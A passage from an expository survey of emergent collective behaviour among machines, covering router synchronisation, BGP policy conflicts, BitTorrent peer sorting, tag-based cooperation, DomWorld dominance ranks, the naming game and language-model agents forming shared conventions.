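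Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, explained how this can happen. A router in their model starts its timer again only after it has finished its current work, which includes reading any update that arrives while it is preparing its own. Suppose it takes 0.11 seconds to prepare an update and the same time to read one:

1. Router A's timer runs out, and A starts to prepare its update.
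2. Router B's timer happens to run out 0.05 seconds later, and B starts on its own update.
3. Each router now has two jobs, preparing its own update and reading the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer ran out.
4. Both start their timers again at that same moment.

A and B now form a cluster. They will separate only if small random variations in their timers make one timer run out at least 0.11 seconds before the other.

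The cluster also tends to grow. A pair has more work to do than a single router, so each of its rounds lasts about 0.11 seconds longer. A round for a cluster of ten lasts about a second longer. Each round, the cluster's updates therefore fall slightly further behind those of the routers outside it, until they coincide with another router's update and that router joins the cluster. A larger cluster drifts faster, so it reaches the next router sooner.

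Floyd and Jacobson simulated twenty routers with an average interval of 121 seconds that varied randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way. In one run, all twenty synchronised within about a day. In another run that differed only in its random numbers, clusters of up to five formed and broke up again.

The change from disorder to order is abrupt as the number of routers grows. In a mathematical model where timing varied randomly by up to 0.11 seconds, groups of fewer than about nine routers were almost always out of step and larger groups almost always in step. With variation of up to 0.3 seconds, the threshold rose to about twenty-two. Adding one router can therefore synchronise a network that had shown no sign of it, and tests on a small network would give no warning. The model explains the effect better than it predicts when it will occur, as its average times were two or three times as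 long as those in simulations.

Making the timing more random breaks up clusters of synchronized routers. A cluster stays together only while its members' timers run out within one processing time of one another, so intervals that vary much more than that will scatter it. Floyd and Jacobson found that variation of ten times the processing time breaks up clusters quickly. As a simple general rule, they suggested choosing each interval at random between half and one and a half times the average. A little randomness is not enough, and can even help bring the first two routers together.

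Engineers could instead build a timer that runs independently of the router's other work. Routers would then no longer influence each other's timing, but nothing would separate routers that started together, for example after a power cut.

Whether clusters last also depends on how the routers are connected. In a ring, every router reads updates from two neighbours, so all do the same amount of work and can stay synchronised. In a star, the central router reads updates from all the others, while each of them reads updates only from the centre. The central router therefore takes longer to finish each round and soon falls out of sync with the rest.

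The routers at the Berkeley laboratory were plainly in step, so this does happen on real networks. In 1992 Floyd and Jacobson also found that messages from Berkeley to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were disappearing every 90 seconds, because routing updates kept some routers too busy to pass on other traffic. But nobody established that those routers were in step with one another, and one router with a large update could cause such losses on its own.

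Even when machines act in unison, they may not have influenced each other. Floyd and Jacobson mention an hourly peak in file transfers, which arose because several users fetched the latest weather map from Colorado on the hour. In a traffic log, this might look much like the activity of synchronized routers. Researchers could distinguish the two by stopping the machines from receiving each other's messages. The routers would then drift out of sync, while the weather map transfers would still peak every hour.

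### Preferences that can never all be satisfied

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. Each network's operator sets its own rules for ranking the available routes, and may rank a longer route first because it is cheaper or because of a contract with a neighbouring network. The operator also chooses which of its routes to offer to other networks.

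Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence*, give a small example of what can go wrong, which they credit to earlier work by two other groups. Networks 1, 2 and 3 all want to reach destination 0, and each has a direct link to it. Each would rather go through one of its neighbours, as long as that neighbour is using its own direct link:

| Network | First choice | Second choice |
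|---|---|---|
| 1 | through 3 | direct |
| 2 | through 1 | direct |
| 3 | through 2 | direct |

Suppose network 2 is going through 1, and the other two are going direct:

1. Network 1 sees that 3 is going direct, so it switches to its first choice and goes through 3.
2. This breaks 2's route, which relied on 1 going direct. Network 2 falls back on its own direct link.
3. Now that 2 is going direct, 3 switches to its first choice and goes through 2.
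4. This breaks 1's route, and 1 goes back to its direct link.
5. Network 2 can go through 1 again, which breaks 3's route, so 3 goes direct. All three are back where they started.

The three networks will go round this loop forever, and no other arrangement of routes would be stable either. In a stable arrangement, each network would route through its neighbour exactly when that neighbour used its direct route. Direct and indirect routes would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

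Two networks are enough to produce collective behaviour. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, describe a pair of networks that each prefer to reach a destination through the other. In each of the two stable outcomes, one network goes direct and the other goes through it, and the order in which they update can decide which outcome they reach. This is close to a convention, and it can be a bad one. According to Griffin (2004), in *BGP Wedgies*, networks can get stuck in a stable arrangement that their operators did not intend. Someone then has to intervene manually to restore the intended one, and no single network has enough information to find the cause.

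Nobody in these examples has made a mistake or wants to harm anyone else. In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, Griffin and Wilfong stress that they are not describing faulty settings. Policies that are reasonable for each network can still be incompatible as a group, so looking for a misbehaving network would be futile.

To find such combinations, Griffin and colleagues looked for a pattern they call a *dispute wheel*, a circle of networks in which each prefers a route through the next one to a route it could otherwise use. They proved that without a dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable outcome, the networks will reach it whatever order they update in, and they will still reach a stable outcome if links fail. Some systems that contain a dispute wheel also have a stable outcome, but one of their examples loses it when a single link fails.

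It is difficult to check in advance whether routing will be stable. Operators often keep their policies private, and even with full information, deciding whether a stable outcome exists is an NP-complete problem, one for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Feamster and colleagues showed that if networks may rank routes independently and withhold any routes they like, stability is guaranteed only if they essentially prefer shorter routes to longer ones, which would mean giving up much of the freedom that made BGP attractive.

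These results are proofs about simplified models. In *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols* (1999), Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong wrote that endless switching did not seem to have happened in practice yet. Three years later, they still did not know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that others had observed.

Business arrangements between networks are one likely reason that internet routing is stable. Feamster and colleagues describe a result by Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford for networks that treat each neighbour as a customer, a provider or an equal. If these networks prefer routes through their customers, and their business ties meet some further conditions, routing will settle. Many operators already preferred such routes because customers pay them. The stability would then come partly from commercial ties, which an observer could not find in the protocol.

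### Choosing on old information

In the routing example, one network's choice can remove another's reason for its choice. The same thing happens when programs choose where to run. Programs move to an idle computer, and once enough of them have moved there, it is no longer idle. In *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies*, Huberman and Hogg (1988) studied what happens when programs make such choices using outdated information. Their chapter appeared in Huberman's *The Ecology of Computation* (1988), a collection about large computing systems that were beginning to resemble social and biological organisations.

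Suppose many programs can each use one of two identical machines. Let *f* be the fraction using machine 1. From time to time each program checks the reported loads and decides where to go. If α is the average rate at which a program reconsiders, and the reports are τ old, then

df/dt = α [ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

Here ρ is the fraction of programs that would choose machine 1 based on the old report. If 70% would choose it and 40% are there now, the number on machine 1 rises. But the programs are responding to the load at time t − τ, which may have changed since then. So they keep arriving after the machine has become crowded, and then keep leaving after it has emptied.

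Whether this dies down depends on how strongly the programs react. Let *k* be the number of percentage points by which ρ falls when the reported load rises by one point, measured near an even split. If *k* is less than 1, every correction is smaller than the disturbance that caused it, and the population settles however old the information is. If *k* is greater than 1, standard mathematics for equations of this kind shows that the load will oscillate once the delay is longer than

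τ* = arccos(−1/k) / (α √(k² − 1))

Suppose each program reconsiders once a minute on average, and a machine's value to a program is the fraction of all programs *not* using it. Programs compare the two machines' values with a random error of standard deviation σ. Then *k* is about 0.8/σ.

| Typical error (σ) | Strength of reaction (k) | Longest delay before oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 13 seconds |
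| 0.4 | 2 | 73 seconds |
| 0.8 or more | less than 1 | none, always settles |

The programs that judge load most accurately are the least stable as a group. When all of them can detect a slight difference in load, they all move to the less busy machine. With larger errors, some programs move to the busier machine by mistake, which makes the overall shift smaller. Larger errors are a poor remedy, however, because many programs will then fail to choose a machine that really is faster.

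A better remedy is for the programs to differ from one another. Suppose each still measures loads accurately (σ = 0.1), but some have a lasting preference for machine 1 and others for machine 2. A program might keep its files on machine 1, for instance, and move only if machine 2 is much less busy. Preferences spread with a standard deviation of *s* have the same effect on the group as raising the error to √(σ² + s²). With *s* at 0.8, *k* falls just below 1 and the oscillations die out at any delay. A small change in load now moves only the few programs that were close to switching.

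Hogg and Huberman showed in 1991 that programmers do not always have to design this variety in. They simulated programs with different strategies and let the successful strategies become more common. A population that began almost uniform became varied enough to stop the fluctuations.

These are results about models, and real programs may not reconsider at random moments or have only two options.

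### Do any of these agents have relationships?

All of these agents interact. Researchers could check whether they also form relationships, Hinde's second level, by replacing one agent mid-run with another of the same type and seeing whether its partners behave differently.

On a shared link, a sender's window reflects how crowded its path has been, but not which senders crowded it. If another sender with the same rate took one sender's place, the rest would behave as before. The same is true of the programs in a computational ecology, because they react only to the total load on each machine. Both populations therefore stay on Hinde's first level, that of interactions.

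The routers that synchronise are a less obvious case, because a cluster of them can last a long time and looks like a group. Its members are the routers whose timers happened to coincide, and any router with the same timing could replace one of them. Yet the cluster draws in other routers and changes when they send their updates, which seems to meet Bülbül's definition of an artificial social fact. Few people would call this a custom, which suggests that the definition is too broad to identify social life.

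Routing comes closest to the second level. Network 1 always treats 3 differently from 2, but only because its operator ranked them that way, perhaps because of a contract. No matter how often a route through 3 fails, network 1 will rank it just as highly the next time it becomes available. The relationship is between the two operators, and the machines carry out its terms. To form relationships of their own, machines would at least need to respond to how each partner has behaved towards them, as programs do in the file-sharing protocol BitTorrent.

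## How can simple exchange rules sort machines into groups and ranks?

The programmer Bram Cohen designed BitTorrent, a protocol for distributing large files. It splits a file into pieces, and the computers downloading the file, known as *peers*, send each other the pieces they already have. Each peer has limited upload capacity, so it chooses which peers to send pieces to based on how much data each has recently sent it.

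### The choking rule

Legout, Liogkas and colleagues (2007), in *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems*, describe the rule that the official program used. A peer *chokes* another when it declines to send it data. A peer with four upload slots repeats these steps every ten seconds:

1. It lists the peers that want pieces it has, leaving out any that have sent it nothing for thirty seconds.
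2. It ranks the rest by how fast they have been sending to it, and gives a slot to each of the top three.
3. It gives the fourth slot to a peer chosen at random, and makes a new random choice every thirty seconds.

The random slot gives newcomers their first pieces and lets peers find faster partners. A peer that already has the whole file, called a *seed*, needs no pieces in return and follows a different rule. In the version that Legout and colleagues tested, seeds served everyone roughly in turn.

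To see what the rule does, suppose six peers can upload 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 kilobytes per second. Each has two regular slots, and each slot carries half its capacity. At first, peer 1 trades with 4 and 6, peer 2 with 4 and 5, and peer 3 with 5 and 6. Then the random trials begin:

1. Peer 1 tries peer 2. Peer 2 now receives 30 from peer 1 and only 10 from peer 5, so it drops 5. Peer 1 receives 25 from peer 2 and only 5 from peer 6, so it drops 6.
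2. Peer 1 tries peer 3. By the same comparison, peer 3 drops 6 and peer 1 drops 4.
3. Peer 2 tries peer 3. Peer 3 drops 5 and peer 2 drops 4.
4. Peers 4, 5 and 6 have lost all their faster partners and can trade only with one another.

| Peer | Uploads | Receives at the start | Receives after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| 4 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
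| 5 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 25 |

The peers have split into a fast group and a slow one, although none had information about groups. Peers 3 and 4 upload at similar speeds, but one now receives almost four times as much as the other. Peer 1 receives less than it gives because no other peer is as fast. Each group is a triangle, so every peer has a clustering coefficient of 1, even though no peer considered whom its partners were trading with.

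### Where the sorting ends

Gai, Mathieu and colleagues proved in *Stratification in P2P Networks* (2006) that this kind of sorting has only one possible end point, provided that everyone ranks the peers in the same order, there are no ties, and nobody joins or leaves. The fastest peer can have any partners it chooses, since none of them could do better elsewhere. Once its slots are full, the second-fastest peer can do the same, and so on down the ranking. A shared ranking also rules out the circular preferences that could keep the three networks in the routing example switching routes forever.

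A small change in the number of slots can join separate groups. If peer 1 had a third slot, it would also trade with peer 4, and all six peers would be connected. In simulations by Gai and colleagues, groups had 7 members when every peer had exactly six slots. When the number varied slightly around six, the average group grew to 1,800 members. Yet the average gap in rank between a peer and its most distant partner fell from 4.71 places to 3.65. An observer who looked only for separate groups would find one huge group and miss that its top and bottom never trade directly.

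Real peers may not reach this end point. The simulated populations settled quickly, but Gai and colleagues let each peer go straight to the best partner available, whereas BitTorrent peers search at random. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, estimated that a peer with an upload capacity of 6,400 kilobytes per second would transfer more than 4 gigabytes before finding a full set of equally fast partners, but many downloads finish long before that.

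### Forty downloads at once

Legout and colleagues tested the rule on real machines in the United States and Canada. Forty peers started downloading a 113-megabyte file at the same time from one seed. Thirteen peers could upload at 20 kilobytes per second, fourteen at 50, and thirteen at 200, which was also the seed's limit. Over thirteen runs, peers in each speed class gave most of their regular slots to others in the same class. The seed took about 650 seconds to send out one complete copy. The fast peers finished soon after that, and the slow peers took much longer.

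Slow peers kept slots open to medium peers for a total of 501,844 seconds, while medium peers kept slots open to slow peers for only 273,985 seconds. A slow peer that gets anything back from a medium peer gains from serving it, but a medium peer can usually find a better partner than a slow one.

Some of the sorting happened simply because the faster peers finished and left, so the slow ones could trade only with each other. One medium peer with a poor connection remained after the rest of its class had gone, so it traded mostly with slow peers at the end. The fast peers' preference for one another is better evidence for the effect of the rule, because they chose partners while all the other peers were still present.

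In a second experiment, on different machines, Legout and colleagues limited the seed to 100 kilobytes per second, and the classes disappeared. Fast peers copied each new piece among themselves almost at once, and then had nothing that other fast peers lacked. So they traded with slower peers, and because they sent data quickly, they took the slots that slower peers would otherwise have given one another. Almost all peers finished at about the same time, however much they had uploaded. The program's rule was unchanged, so the classes depended on the supply of new pieces as well as on the rule.

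These partnerships pass the test that senders on a shared link failed, because an equally fast stranger that replaced a peer's partner would have to earn its slot before it received the same treatment. The relationship is shallow, though, since a partner that stops sending loses its slot within about half a minute, however much it sent before.

### Paying each partner as little as possible

An ordinary BitTorrent peer divides its upload capacity equally among the peers it serves. Piatek and colleagues measured the capacities of peers at about 300,000 internet addresses and calculated how much a peer had to send before a partner was likely to send something back. Above about 14 kilobytes per second, a return was almost certain. A peer sending 100 kilobytes per second to each partner could cut its rate to 15 and reduce its chance of a return by only 1%, but a further cut to 10 would reduce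 it by roughly 40%. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) argues that researchers were wrong to describe the protocol's incentives as tit-for-tat. In effect, peers bid for slots, and a peer gains nothing by sending far more than it needs to win one.

Piatek and colleagues built a program, BitTyrant, to exploit this. For each possible partner it keeps two estimates: *d*, how fast the partner will send data, and *u*, how much BitTyrant must upload to receive it. It ranks partners by *d*/*u* and works down the list until it has used up its capacity. If a partner does not send data in return, BitTyrant raises *u* for that partner by 20%. If a partner has sent data for three rounds in a row, it lowers *u* by 10%.

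Piatek and colleagues then ran BitTyrant and a popular ordinary client simultaneously in 114 real groups of downloaders, limiting each program to uploading 128 kilobytes per second. BitTyrant's median download was 1.72 times as fast, and a quarter of its downloads were at least twice as fast. It gained little where seeds were slow, or where it happened to start with poor partners.

Piatek and colleagues call the excess that fast peers upload "altruism", but it arises because the program divides upload capacity equally and users keep the default settings. Slower peers depend on this excess. Piatek's team also found that an owner gains by switching to BitTyrant whether or not others have switched, but that average performance can fall if everybody switches, much as it can on a link where no sender backs off.

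BitTyrant stores more information about its partners than an ordinary peer does, and it treats each one differently. But it bases its estimates entirely on its partners' past behavior, so it is still at order zero.

### Groups whose members remember nothing

Agents that keep no record of one another can also form groups that keep free riding low. The idea came from simulations with *tags*, which are visible labels with no meaning of their own. Agents interact only with others that carry the same tag, copy both the tag and the behaviour of agents that score higher, and occasionally change either at random. *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks* (Hales, 2004) adapted this to computer networks by replacing the tag with an agent's list of links. *Applying a socially inspired technique (tags) to improve cooperation in P2P networks* (Hales and Edmonds, 2005) developed the approach through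 three simulation models, none of which relied on explicit reciprocity, reputation or trust.

Hales first tried the method on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 1.9 and the other earns almost nothing. If both defect, neither earns much. An agent therefore never does worse by defecting, whatever its partner does. The simulation repeats four steps:

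1. Each agent plays a game with one of its neighbours, chosen at random.
2. The program picks pairs of agents at random from the whole network and compares their average earnings.
3. The agent that earned less drops all its links. It copies the other agent's strategy and links, and adds a link to that agent.
4. After copying, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its strategy, and a 1 in 100 chance of swapping all its links for a single link to a random agent.

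Every agent started as a defector, but at least 99% became cooperators, and networks of many thousands of agents took no longer to reach that level than smaller ones.

Copying the highest earners might seem to favour defectors. To see why it does not, consider a group of ten agents that are all linked to one another:

| Defectors in the group | Average earned by a defector | Average earned by a cooperator |
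|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 10 | about 0 | – |

The first defector does very well, so other agents copy it. But they copy its links as well as its strategy, so the new defectors join the same group and exploit the same few cooperators. By the time there are six defectors, each earns less than a member of a group without defectors. When the program compares a defector with a member of such a group, the defector loses and moves to the other group as a cooperator.

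Cooperation can start among defectors because a lone cooperator earns about as little as they do. If another agent happens to copy it, the two are linked and can earn 1 from each other. Links also have to change more often than strategies, probably so that new groups can form faster than defectors appear in the old ones.

Hales also simulated a file-sharing network in which agents could spend their capacity on their own searches or on answering other agents'. An agent's score was the number of its own searches that succeeded, so it had a reason to neglect the others. When links and behaviour stayed fixed, each agent made about 49 searches per round and about 20 succeeded. With the copying rule, agents made fewer searches, but the number that succeeded rose above 30.

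Hales compares the process to ostracism, but no agent expels another or detects a broken rule. Agents leave because the program has matched them with another agent that earned more. Free riders therefore lose their neighbours without any norm against free riding. The agents also have no relationships, since each would treat a stranger with the same links exactly as it treats its current neighbour.

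The method needs agents to report their earnings truthfully and to let others copy them. Hales had not tested it against agents that never stop free riding, and thought that many of them might do serious damage. The worst kind might exploit one group after another, leaving each before it collapsed. Early results also suggested that the network tends to break into disconnected parts, which would be a problem for file sharing. In *Friends for Free*, Hales and Arteconi (2005) proposed a successor that lets peers build and manage their own "friendship" networks.

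### Ranks from winning and losing

DomWorld is a simulation that the primatologist Charlotte Hemelrijk developed, from earlier work by Paulien Hogeweg, to explain rank among monkeys and apes. Its agents wander over a flat surface and move towards the others when they stray too far. When one comes very close to another, it may start a fight, but only if its own dominance score is at least as high. The chance that agent *i* beats agent *j* is

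p = Dom<sub>i</sub> / (Dom<sub>i</sub> + Dom<sub>j</sub>)

After the fight, *i*'s score changes by

(w − p) × StepDom

where *w* is 1 if *i* won and 0 if it lost, and *StepDom* is a constant that stands for the intensity of aggression. The score of *j* changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The winner then advances a little and the loser runs away.

Suppose two agents each have a score of 10 and StepDom is 1. Each has an even chance, so the winner goes up to 10.5 and the loser down to 9.5. In a second fight, the first winner has a 52.5% chance. If it wins again, it gains only 0.475, and if it loses, it gives up 0.525. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (2022) describes such outcomes as self-reinforcing, because each win makes the next more likely. But the favourite also has less to gain and more to lose, and the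 two effects cancel exactly. The average change for agent *i* is

p × (1 − p) × StepDom + (1 − p) × (−p) × StepDom = 0

This holds for any two scores, except where a floor of 0.01 keeps them positive. No agent's score therefore rises on average, however high it already is. The scores still spread out, as gamblers' winnings do in a fair game. After a hundred fights between the two agents, each will typically be nearly 5 points away from 10. If StepDom is 0.1, the typical distance is only half a point.

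Hemelrijk used this to explain why some primate species have steep hierarchies and others are more egalitarian. On this account, both kinds of species follow the same rules, but fights are more intense in those with steep hierarchies.

In *Agent-based modelling as scientific method*, Bryson, Ando and Lehmann (2007) rebuilt DomWorld to check it. The model has a short list of rules, but according to Bryson's web page *Analysis and Replication of Hemelrijk's DomWorld*, several students tried to reproduce the results from the published papers, and none succeeded until Lehmann found a missing piece.

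The rebuilt model behaved as Hemelrijk had reported. Bryson and colleagues ran it forty times with four males, whose scores began at 16, and four females, whose scores began at 8. When StepDom was high, the scores spread widely and some females came to outrank some males. When it was a tenth as high, the scores hardly moved and the females stayed at the bottom.

Bryson and colleagues rejected the model as an account of macaques, the monkeys they compared it with. An average female in the model has a one in three chance of beating an average male with twice her score. Among real macaques with steep hierarchies, such upsets almost never happen, and adult ranks rarely change. The researchers concluded that the widening gaps in the model were "high-gain random fluctuations" rather than a rank order becoming clearer. The model also predicts that females will fight more when they are fertile, but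 field observations of one egalitarian species showed no increase.

De Vries (2009), in *On using the DomWorld model to evaluate dominance ranking methods*, also criticised the model's arithmetic for producing unrealistically large swings in low-ranking agents' chances of winning. If two agents each have a score of 1 rather than 10, for example, a single fight raises the winner's chance in the next one from 50% to 75%. *Female Dominance over Males in Primates* (2008), which uses the model, acknowledges that it is not fitted to primate data and leaves out kinship and coalitions.

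Another DomWorld result that held up is that high-ranking agents tend to be near the centre of the group, as in many real troops, although no agent has any information about where the centre is. Bryson and colleagues gave twenty agents fixed ranks that fights could not change, and the high-ranking agents still ended up nearer the centre. This happened only when winners advanced as well as losers fleeing. These movements are therefore enough to turn ranks into positions, whatever produces ranks among macaques.

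The criticism concerns monkeys, so it does not affect the finding that programs in DomWorld form ranks by this rule. But these ranks do not consist of relationships, because the agents read one another's scores exactly and remember no opponents. An agent that has lost to the same rival ten times treats that rival as it would treat a stranger with the same score.

### What a pattern reveals about the agents

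Attwood, Cañamero and te Boekhorst, in *SimianWorld*, point out that researchers commonly attribute the complex societies of primates to intelligence and those of insects to self-organisation. BitTorrent and DomWorld show that agents far simpler than primates or insects can produce patterns that resemble a class system or a hierarchy. An observer therefore cannot infer from such a pattern that the machines are intelligent. Picault and Collinot (1998), in *Designing Social Cognition Models for Multi-Agent Systems through Simulating Primate Societies*, recommend starting with very simple agents and making them more complex only when the simple model proves incomplete.

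The fact that a simple rule can reproduce the pattern also doesn't show that the agents are simple. In DomWorld, males give way to fertile females because the females have won more fights and risen in rank, but the evidence suggests that this explanation is wrong for macaques.

In both BitTorrent and DomWorld, some agents end up above others, and a single snapshot can't show that the causes differ. Researchers could tell the causes apart by rerunning each population with different random numbers. In BitTorrent, the same fast peers would come out on top each time, because they were faster to begin with. In a DomWorld where all agents started equal, the top agents would change from run to run.

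Researchers can also probe a single agent. An ordinary BitTorrent peer and a BitTyrant peer with the same partners might look identical on a map of the network. But if a partner served each of them steadily for a minute, the ordinary peer would keep dividing its upload capacity equally, while BitTyrant would start to upload less to that partner.

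## How do agents settle on shared words, conventions and protocols?

In the protocols described so far, engineers decided in advance what every message meant. Researchers have also built populations of agents that start with no shared meanings and must develop their own.

### Machines that evolved a code

*Synthetic Ethology* (MacLennan, 1992) describes a population of a hundred simple machines. Each has a *situation*, a number from 0 to 7 that no other machine can detect. They can all detect one shared symbol, also a number from 0 to 7. On its turn, a machine either replaces the shared symbol or guesses the situation of the machine that last wrote the symbol. A correct guess earns both machines a point.

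The machines have no memory, and no rule gives any symbol a meaning. Each machine follows an inherited table of 64 entries, one for every combination of symbol and situation. After every machine has had 50 turns, the program removes one machine and combines the tables of two others to make a replacement, with an occasional random change. High scorers are more likely to become parents and less likely to be removed.

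As a control, MacLennan started again from the same population and overwrote the shared symbol with a random one at every opportunity. In a third version, the machines could also learn. After a wrong guess, a machine changed the relevant entry in its table to the correct answer, but its offspring did not inherit the change.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Symbols overwritten at random | 6.31 |
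| Communication possible | 11.63 |
| Communication and learning possible | 59.65 |

Pure guessing scores 6.25. In a typical run with learning, scores began at about 45 and evolution raised them to 55. Most of the benefit of learning was there from the start because situations stayed the same for ten turns, so a machine that guessed wrong once could then be right up to nine times.

MacLennan also counted how often each symbol occurred with each situation. When random symbols replaced the real ones, every symbol occurred with much the same mix of situations. When communication was possible, symbol 4 occurred with situation 6 in 86% of its recent uses. However, the code never became one-to-one. Symbol 7 stood for situations 1 and 3 about equally often, perhaps because two subpopulations used it differently.

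Scores rose slightly even in the control. MacLennan found that some machines wrote symbols only in certain situations, so others could beat chance by guessing only those situations, whatever the symbol. MacLennan calculated that a population doing this with three situations would average 20.83. A population that could communicate but not learn reached only about 20 in a run ten times as long as the others. A high score is therefore poor evidence of communication unless researchers compare it with a control or look at how the machines use the symbols.

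Without learning, the machines in this experiment don't adjust to each other during their lifetimes, so a shared code can arise only through selection. Selection can easily fail to produce one. In earlier versions, only the two top scorers bred, and communication never evolved, apparently because the first machines to signal scored lower than machines that guessed well.

### The naming game

In the *naming game*, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995, agents adjust to one another directly. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), studied a minimal version. The agents need a name for one object, and all of them start with no words. The simulation repeats these steps:

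1. The program picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer.
2. The speaker sends a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has that word, both agents delete all their other words.
4. If the hearer does not have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Here is one possible run with four agents:

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | A | B | C | D | Words stored |
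|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | bo (new) | bo | bo | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | C to D | ki (new) | bo | bo | ki | ki | 4 |
| 3 | A to C | bo | bo | bo | ki, bo | ki | 5 |
| 4 | D to B | ki | bo | bo, ki | ki, bo | ki | 6 |
| 5 | B to C | bo | bo | bo | bo | ki | 4 |
| 6 | A to D | bo | bo | bo | bo | ki, bo | 5 |
| 7 | C to D | bo | bo | bo | bo | bo | 4 |

After game 4, the two words are equally common. In game 5, B could just as well have sent "ki", which would have left three of the four agents with only that word. The rules guarantee that the agents will eventually agree, but which word they agree on depends on chance.

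Baronchelli and colleagues gave a simple proof that the agents are certain to agree on one word eventually. From any state, there is some chance that one agent will speak twice to each of the others, using the same word every time, which would leave everyone with only that word. If the game goes on long enough, such a sequence is bound to happen.

To estimate how much memory the agents need, suppose that when the lists are longest, each of N agents holds *x* words. The population has about N/2 different words, so the chance that a hearer knows the speaker's word is about 2x/N. A failed game adds one word to the population's total, and a successful one removes about 2x, because both agents delete nearly everything. At the peak, additions and deletions balance. Since most games still fail at that point,

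1 ≈ (2x/N) × 2x

and *x* is proportional to √N. The whole population therefore stores a number of words proportional to N<sup>3/2</sup>. In simulations, the number of games before consensus grew at about the same rate. In a population a hundred times larger, each agent has to store ten times as many words and play ten times as many games.

Larger populations also reach agreement more suddenly. The final switch from disorder to consensus lasts for a number of games proportional to N<sup>5/4</sup>, so in a population 10,000 times larger it takes up a tenth as large a share of the run. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, later proved that the time to consensus cannot grow much more slowly than the simulations had suggested. The paper also proves that once only two words remain, the game finishes in a time that grows no faster than the logarithm of the population.

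A newcomer with a different word would eventually have to give it up, so the shared word meets Bülbül's definition of an artificial social fact. But the agents store only words, not who used them, so they share a convention without having any relationships with one another.

### Language-model agents play the game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language-model agents play a version of this game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025). In the main experiment, the program repeatedly paired two of 24 copies of the same model. Each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

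Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the points from its last five games. It described a game against one other player and did not mention a population, so agents had no incentive to bring the whole group into agreement. The researchers shuffled the order of the letters for every agent in every game so that agents could not agree simply by picking the first one.

The models tested were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Populations of every model settled on a single letter, and all except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by the fifteenth round. Llama 3 populations also reached consensus with 200 agents, and with pools of 2 to 26 letters.

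Some of this agreement needed little interaction. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose A before playing. The main experiment used ten letters, not including A. Individual agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2 showed no significant preference among these letters, but their populations still settled on some more often than others.

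### Where the group's preference comes from

In a simpler test, Flint Ashery and colleagues had agents choose between two letters, Q and M. They first asked each model to choose thousands of times with an empty memory, then ran 40 populations of each model.

| Model | First choices for M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
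| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. The Llama models show a clear collective preference, but Claude's is uncertain because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

The cause is how the models respond to their memories. Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter about 99% of the time after a successful first game and switched to their partner's letter about 97% of the time after a failure. These rates were similar for Q and M, but choices in the third game favored M. An agent that played M against Q, switched, and then played Q against M chose M in its third game 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in their third game. Other agents then met M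 more often, which made M more likely to succeed.

A single agent shows the collective bias when it receives the right history. The researchers describe the bias as hard to deduce from isolated agents, which is true when the agents' memories are empty. The bias is weakly emergent in La Malfa's sense, because one can derive the group's preference from a complete record of how one agent responds.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention?

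Flint Ashery and colleagues next filled every agent's memory with successful games played with one letter. They introduced *committed* agents, which always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of them that could get the rest to switch.

| Model | Population | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
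| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%, depending on their assumptions. Among the language models, it depended heavily on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents.

These figures are rough. The researchers ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. For the other three models, the researchers counted a convention as overturned only if the change happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

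### Did the models already know the game?

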